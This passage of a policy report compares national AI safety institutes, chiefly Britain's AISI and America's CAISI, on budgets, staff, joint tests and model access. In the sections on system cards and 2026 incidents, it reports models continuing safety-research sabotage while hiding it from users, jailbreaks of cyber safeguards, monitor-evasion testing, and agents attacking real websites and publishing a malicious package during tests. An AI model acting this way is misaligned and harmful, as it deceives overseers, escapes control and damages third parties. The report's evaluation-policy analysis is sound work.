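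But the results are little help in judging the most severe risks. A model that treats every ethnic group fairly in Malay might still be able to attack a company network. To assess that risk, Singapore and Japan have to build expensive tests of their own or rely on someone else's.

### Canada, India and others: existing research institutes

Canada gives more than half of its institute's money to researchers outside government. The federal innovation department leads the institute, and the National Research Council, a government research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes a further research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that already ran much of the national AI strategy. CIFAR receives C$27 million for the programme.

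That leaves C$23 million for everything else. If the money covers five years, the department and the research council have C$4.6 million a year ($3.3 million), enough for 18 specialists at most. On the same assumption, CIFAR's programme has C$5.4 million a year, but it awarded only C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). To spend the whole amount within the five years, it would have to award about C$6.2 million a year from 2026.

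Grants build expertise that an institute can draw on later. Canada has strong university groups, including Mila in Montreal, and a researcher can take a grant without giving up an academic career. But grants are a poor way to get a particular model tested quickly. If a developer offered Canada two weeks of access to an unreleased model, the government couldn't write a call for proposals, review the applications and fund a team in time.

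The research programme also began with different priorities from AISI's. According to Lowey (*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, 2025), the programme focuses first on known current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that much more intelligent systems could threaten human survival. Canada has still put some effort into the longer-term problem, announcing in July 2025 that its institute and CIFAR would join AISI in funding alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025).

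The Canadian institute's official task includes testing models, but when it launched in 2024, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the government hadn't decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to models before their release. The institute's clearest published testing since then has been in joint exercises with other countries.

India announced its institute in January 2025 and chose a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office coordinates work at universities and other research bodies. Indian researchers have received public money for projects on reducing bias, making models forget particular data, and detecting deepfakes. These projects produce useful tools, but tools such as deepfake detectors don't measure what frontier models can do. India isn't among the ten members of the international testing network, so it can't rely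 on the network's exercises to cover what it doesn't test itself, as the members do.

The French and South Korean institutes also rely on existing bodies. The French institute, INESIA, links four without creating a new legal entity. One is the national cyber security agency, which employs the kind of specialists that a new institute struggles to hire. South Korea placed its institute inside a large state-funded electronics and telecommunications laboratory. Both institutes can probably draw on more expertise than their own staff have, although borrowed specialists may have other priorities.

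### The international network's joint tests

The institutes pool some of their work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

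The network has published three joint exercises:

| Date | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, several languages |
| February 2025; full report in June | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages |
| July 2025 | UK, Singapore, Japan | A mix of open and closed models | Agents: data leakage, fraud and cyber attack |

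The November 2024 test was a trial run to find out whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results from the same model.

The language test was much larger. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model marked the answers, and speakers of the languages also reviewed them.

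The models' protections varied between languages and types of harm. The quality of the automated marking also varied, which could hide a real difference. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts in English and 24% in Kiswahili, but the automated marker misses 5% of harmful answers in English and 20% in Kiswahili. It would record rates of 19% and 19.2%, and the model would look about equally safe in both languages.

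Translation also caused problems. A literal translation can turn a natural request into one that no native speaker would write, and the model may then refuse because it misinterprets the request. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human markers need clearer instructions. The scores for the two models went out of date quickly, but institutes can still use these lessons to test newer models.

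The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants in the language test. Researchers at places such as Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, contributed for Australia months before the government announced an institute. A country can therefore take part without a dedicated institute if it has a few capable researchers.

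AISI reports that the same nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise on agents. The United States isn't on its list. (Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, possibly because it includes every member of the network.) The exercise covered leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

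Singapore led the work on leakage and fraud. In a leakage test, an agent might be asked to send a customer an invoice from a folder that also contains staff salaries. It would fail if it attached the wrong file. AISI led the cyber work. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

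The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks and were mainly interested in how to run such tests properly, so the exercise shouldn't be read as a ranking of models. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a small choice in the set-up, such as how many steps the agent may take, can determine whether the agent succeeds. Two institutes that choose differently may report different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

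### Does sharing fill the expensive gaps?

So far, the network has mainly broadened testing where it is cheap. Suppose translating and checking each of the 6,000 prompts took six minutes, and a person then spent three minutes on each of the two models' answers. The work would take 1,200 hours and cost $120,000 at $100 an hour, or about $13,000 for each of the nine participants. Even an institute with Australia's first-year budget could afford that. The cyber tasks were already public, so the participants could obtain them at little cost.

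None of the three exercises involved a laboratory trial, a nuclear test or a large private cyber range. The best example of institutes sharing an expensive test came outside the network's exercises, when CAISI used AISI's range to test Kimi K3. But those two institutes have the most money and the closest access to developers. AISI also has a cooperation agreement with Singapore's institute, according to Lloyd, but no comparable joint test has appeared.

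How much sharing could save depends on which part of a test is expensive. If it costs $F$ to build a test and each of $n$ institutes then spends $v$ to run it, the cost to each is

$$\frac{F}{n}+v$$

A cyber range costs an estimated $270,000 to build and about $850 to run for ten attempts with one model. If nine institutes shared one range, each would pay about $31,000, almost 90% less than it would alone. Sharing a set of week-long tasks for testing loss of control would also save money, since people need to be timed on them only once. Sharing could therefore fill gaps in both cyber and loss-of-control testing.

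The main obstacle to sharing a private range is secrecy, because each institute that holds a copy makes a leak more likely. The owner could instead keep the range on its own computers and let partners run models there. This would protect the test but leave the partners dependent on the owner's staff and schedule.

In biology, running the trial accounts for most of the cost, so sharing the design saves little. If $300,000 of a $1.4 million trial went on designing the tasks and the marking scheme, nine institutes that shared the design but ran their own trials would still pay about $1.1 million each. It would be better to divide one large trial between them, as hospitals do when they test a drug. Hong and colleagues' trial would have needed about 770 people to detect a doubling of a 6% success rate. Nine institutes could each recruit 86 people and pay them a total of about $260,000 per site.

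A trial split this way would need the same tasks, models and marking at every site. The institutes have practised agreeing on such details in the language and agent exercises. Each site would also need a suitable laboratory and trained staff, which could easily cost more than paying the participants. The governments would have to decide in advance who could see the results, because a trial that found a large uplift would also reveal which tasks a model makes easier for a novice.

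## Do money and staff explain the differences in coverage?

Money and staff probably explain much of why AISI tests more deeply than CAISI. They explain much less about which subjects CAISI works on, which unreleased models an institute can access, or how much of its work is public.

If money and staff explain the differences in coverage, then giving an institute more money and technical staff, and changing nothing else, would lead it to test more risk domains or test them more thoroughly. The effect on breadth is doubtful, because question sets are so cheap that even CAISI could afford them in most domains. An effect on depth is more plausible, because steps 3 and 4 of the coverage scale require specialists, participants and a lot of computing.

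### The case for money and staff

AISI has six to nine times as much money as CAISI and has reached step 4 in five domains. CAISI's published work has reached that step only in cyber attack and one part of safeguards, and most of the smaller institutes are further behind. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

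We can also see how money made a few tests deeper. AISI's persuasion researchers recruited as many people as their budget, schedule and recruitment platform allowed. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 was still improving on AISI's cyber tests at the limits of 50 million tokens for each narrow task and 100 million on the cyber ranges. With a smaller token budget, AISI would have underestimated the model.

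CAISI's test of Kimi K3 is perhaps the best example. CAISI reached step 4 in cyber as soon as it could use AISI's range, which suggests that it already had the skill to use a range but lacked the range itself. But it also means that an institute with a small budget can reach step 4 if a richer one shares its tests.

Another argument comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

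### What the system cards contain

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has four sections on AISI's tests and none on CAISI's:

| Subject | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | GPT-5.6 Sol completed "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts. On a range with more protections, it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 |
| Sabotage of safety research | No confirmed sabotage without prompting. The model continued sabotage already under way in about 1% of runs, usually without telling the user |
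| Monitoring | Monitors that read the model's reasoning caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably than monitors that saw only its actions |
| Safeguards | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours |

AISI also appears in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from the same month, which reports its cyber range tests.

The card for GPT-5.5, published in April, describes a different case, in which the poorer institute, CAISI, did the biology testing. CAISI tested the model in cyber and biology before release, and AISI tested it for cyber and safeguards. OpenAI gave CAISI the launch version and a version with reduced refusals. With other parts of the US government, CAISI examined whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in invented scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in dangerous ability compared with a version of GPT-5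 that didn't refuse requests. CAISI's cyber specialists also probed the model by hand and found it slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

CAISI's biology work is therefore somewhat deeper than its own publications suggest. Scenarios built for experts are closer to step 3 than to step 2, although OpenAI doesn't mention any comparison with people.

CAISI had the same annual budget in April as in July, so a lack of money can't easily explain why it appears in one OpenAI card and not in the next. By July, however, the centre had changed directors, and officials had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

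A developer also decides what goes into its card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card credits the non-profit SecureBio with the outside biology tests and lists none by AISI, which has the expertise. An institute may be missing from a card only because someone else covered the subject. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 attributes one finding to an unnamed testing partner.

### Access to models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Singapore and Japan could not have tested the model, however much money they had, because they didn't have access to it.

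Access may itself depend partly on money, because a company gains more from sharing a model with skilled testers. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) describes how closely AISI used to work with Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences because of their findings. AISI probably could not have provided this help without a strong technical team.

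But a large budget doesn't guarantee access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. TNW summarises that report but did not verify it independently. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Nobody had reported a cut in AISI's budget or staff.

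Anthropic hasn't explained the decision. The company limits Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but Ticong points out that the previous model had a similar restriction and AISI could still test it. British officials fear that American companies are becoming more protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports a related worry that Washington alone will end up reviewing frontier models. So far the case looks like an exception, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

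Coverage also depends on how long an institute has to test a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI reports that it did not complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. More money doesn't extend a developer's deadline, though a larger team might have finished more of the tests in the time available.

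Access explains the gap between AISI and the smaller institutes better than the gap between AISI and CAISI. CAISI, the American centre, has agreements with five leading developers, and the Financial Times reported that American organisations comparable to AISI got access to Mythos 5.1. If access were the main cause of deep testing, CAISI should test at least as deeply as AISI. The EU got access later, despite its new legal powers over developers. Its cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, when Anthropic had already released the next version.

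### The changes of task in 2025

Both institutes received new names and instructions in 2025, so we can compare what each tested before and after.

Little changed in Britain when the institute was renamed. Kyle had said the new name described work it was already doing, and the published tests support him. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of testing in cyber, chemistry and biology, which began well before the renaming. AISI also continued its research on persuasion and loss of control.

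The instructions added some work. After Kyle created the criminal misuse team, AISI developed its method for measuring how much models help with fraud. AISI has also tested several Chinese open-weight models since Kyle told it to examine models from any country, though it might have done so anyway as those models became more capable.

The American change had more effect. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce told the centre to assess "malign foreign influence" from rival countries' systems. The centre's published tests then shifted from unreleased American models to Chinese models.

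Instructions explain CAISI's choice of subjects much better than money does, because its appropriation was $10 million both before and after the change. Any American tester might have paid more attention to Chinese models as they improved, but CAISI probably would not have counted Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers without the instruction about foreign influence.

The department named biology and chemistry as priorities, so its priorities don't explain why the institute's published tests in those fields are shallow. The likelier causes are money, the need for secrecy, and dependence on other agencies.

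### Expertise held by other agencies

Nuclear and radiological weapons are the clearest case against the claim that money explains the differences in coverage. AISI is by far the best-funded institute, but it has published no more on these weapons than CAISI has. The people who could write and grade a credible test work in weapons programmes, and a larger budget for AISI wouldn't bring them to the institute.

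Both institutes also use outside expertise in other domains. CAISI's biology test of GPT-5.5 relied on unnamed government partners. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that AISI works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess what models can do in sciences with civilian and military uses.

Neither institute's budget includes the salaries of these partners, so comparing budgets can exaggerate the difference in resources. If agencies contributed work worth $10 million a year to each institute, CAISI's resources would rise from $10 million to $20 million and AISI's from $88 million to $98 million, reducing the ratio between them from 8.8 to 4.9. The ratio would fall further if the American agencies contributed more than the British ones.

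Borrowing expertise from older agencies helps less with persuasion or jailbreaks, because few of them have specialists in either. An institute has to build those teams itself, and AISI has a large lead over CAISI in both areas.

### Unpublished work

CAISI may do more than it publishes. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in July, and most of its evaluations remain unpublished.

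This affects how much we can infer from the July system cards. Suppose that before the June halt, a developer would have mentioned a CAISI test 70% of the time, and that afterwards it would do so only 20% of the time. If we start out thinking it equally likely that CAISI did or didn't test GPT-5.6, the card's silence should move us as follows:

| Chance that the card would mention a CAISI test | Chance that CAISI didn't test the model, given no mention |
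|---|---|
| 70% | 77% |
| 20% | 56% |

The percentages in the first column are guesses, but the comparison shows why the cards are weak evidence after June. They are better evidence that CAISI's findings weren't reaching the public.

AISI keeps much of its research private too. Counting unpublished work would narrow the gap between the institutes only if CAISI withholds a larger share than AISI does. That seems likely, given the halt and the number of evaluations CAISI has completed. We can't tell whether the gap would close completely, because the number of unpublished tests doesn't measure how thorough they were.

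### When testing changed but the budget didn't

Comparing an institute with its own past is often more useful than comparing it with another country's institute, because many other things stay the same. Four changes happened without any known change in regular funding:

| Institute and period | What happened | Change in testing or its visibility |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2024 to 2025 | New instructions and leadership | Published tests moved from unreleased American models to released Chinese ones |
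| CAISI, April to July 2026 | Another new director; halt to publications | Named in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 but not in the one for GPT-5.6 |
| AISI, July to September 2026 | Agents attacked real targets during a cyber test | AISI began testing directly for unsanctioned attacks |
| AISI, September 2026 | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | No pre-release test of that model |

CAISI's appropriation was flat from 2024 to 2026, so it can't explain changes in the centre's output over that time. Inflation, departures and the temporary loan changed CAISI's real resources somewhat. The loan may have helped it publish four reports on frontier models in 2026, but it can't explain why those reports didn't cover American models.

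### Did the incidents bring the money?

Larger budgets and broader coverage could also share a cause. A government may give its institute more money because models have started to look dangerous, and the same danger gives the institute more to test.

The British increase of £120 million in October 2026 followed a summer of AI testing incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. When the model couldn't reach its target, it broke into a real website with the same name. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, apparently treating this as part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

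AISI also had an accident. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 test runs that AISI reviewed. By September, AISI was testing for this kind of attack. The Treasury didn't announce the new money until October, so the increase can't have led to these tests, though AISI's existing budget made them possible.

It is less clear that the incidents caused the increase. The Indian Express reported a total of £360 million in May. If that figure already included the extra money, ministers had decided on the increase before the summer's events, possibly because of Mythos Preview in April.

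The sequence was similar in the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million a year for CAISI in June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. At a House hearing in July, the day after the disclosure, he cited it as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent.

### What so few cases can establish

A simple model shows why comparing AISI with CAISI can't settle the question. Let $\Delta C$ be the difference in coverage between two institutes, and suppose it is the sum of the effects of differences in money and staff ($M$), access ($A$), instructions ($I$) and borrowed expertise ($E$):

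$$\Delta C = a\,\Delta M + b\,\Delta A + c\,\Delta I + d\,\Delta E$$

The comparison gives us one equation with four unknown effects, $a$ to $d$, so many combinations would fit equally well. We also don't know the difference in coverage, $\Delta C$, accurately, because some work is unpublished. Adding the smaller institutes helps only a little, since most of them have less money, less access and different priorities all at once.

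Changes within one institute are more informative because $\Delta M$ is close to zero. CAISI's change of subjects in 2025 suggests that $c$ matters, and AISI's loss of Mythos 5.1 shows that $b$ does. The loss of Mythos 5.1 also refutes the claim that money is sufficient for good coverage, but one case can't establish how large the effect of money usually is.

Money, staff and access to models affect coverage more like factors that multiply than amounts that add up. An institute without access to an unreleased model can't test it, however large its budget. One with good access but no specialists can run only basic tests. Because the effect of each factor depends on the others, no single percentage of the gap in coverage is due to money.

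There is no case yet in which an institute's funding changed and everything else stayed the same. AISI's extra £120 million might provide one if American developers keep sharing their models and ministers don't change the institute's instructions. A larger budget for CAISI would be harder to interpret, because the White House is also changing how the centre operates.

### What would more money change?

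Obernolte has argued for about $100 million a year because Congress expects extra work from CAISI, according to FedScoop. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with the $20 million in Obernolte's bill, CAISI could do something similar to its present work, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The two men are talking about different sums, so both could be right. Bullock also said it would be good if the American government could do what AISI does, which would cost far more than $20 million.

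Whether $20 million would make a large difference depends on what happens to the loan. Compared with the appropriation alone, it is an increase of $10 million. Compared with the roughly $15 million that CAISI could spend in 2026, it is an increase of only $5 million. Suppose that three quarters of any increase goes on staff at $215,000 each, and the rest on contractors, participants and computing:

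| Increase | Extra staff | Left for tests | What the remainder could buy, by the earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 17 | $1.25 million | A new cyber range and week-long tasks for testing loss of control, but no laboratory trial |
| $10 million | 35 | $2.5 million | Both of these and one laboratory trial |

Bullock's description fits the smaller increase well. With the larger one, CAISI could reach step 4 in biology by running its own trial, which would be more than a small improvement. But it could afford such a trial only about once a year, and each would probably be too small to produce a precise result.

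With a $100 million budget, CAISI would be limited by how many people it could hire and keep. If it spent three quarters of the money on staff, it could pay about 350 people, ten times its estimated present size. But if it hired 40 people a year and they stayed four years on average, it would never have more than 160 staff. To maintain 350, it would have to hire about 87 a year. AISI grew to about 200 people in roughly three years, a net gain of about 67 a year. At that pace CAISI would need nearly five years to reach 350, and it recruits under stricter nationality rules.

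A staff of 160 would cost about $34 million a year, leaving $66 million, which is more than NIST's entire AI budget for 2026. CAISI could spend it on contractors, but there are few of them and they also work for other clients. SecureBio, for example, has worked for CAISI, the EU and OpenAI. If governments suddenly offered much more money, some of it would probably go into higher fees or draw testers away from other clients until new firms had trained more people.

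Other inputs are easier to buy quickly. CAISI could almost immediately pay for far more tokens and for thousands of participants in a persuasion study. A biology trial five times the size of Hong and colleagues' would cost around $7 million, excluding laboratory costs. CAISI can't afford that now, but it would take only about 7% of a $100 million budget. A sensible budget increase would therefore cover these expenses first and pay for more specialists over several years.

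More money wouldn't give CAISI the right to publish its findings, and Transformer argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give CAISI enough authority. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence inside government. Jade Leung, for instance, has advised the prime minister on AI while helping to lead the institute.

Congress is considering whether to move CAISI, as well as whether to change its budget. Obernolte's bill would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The wider draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, partly because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. A move to Energy would bring CAISI closer to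 the weapons laboratories and might improve its testing of AI models for nuclear risks more than a large budget increase would.
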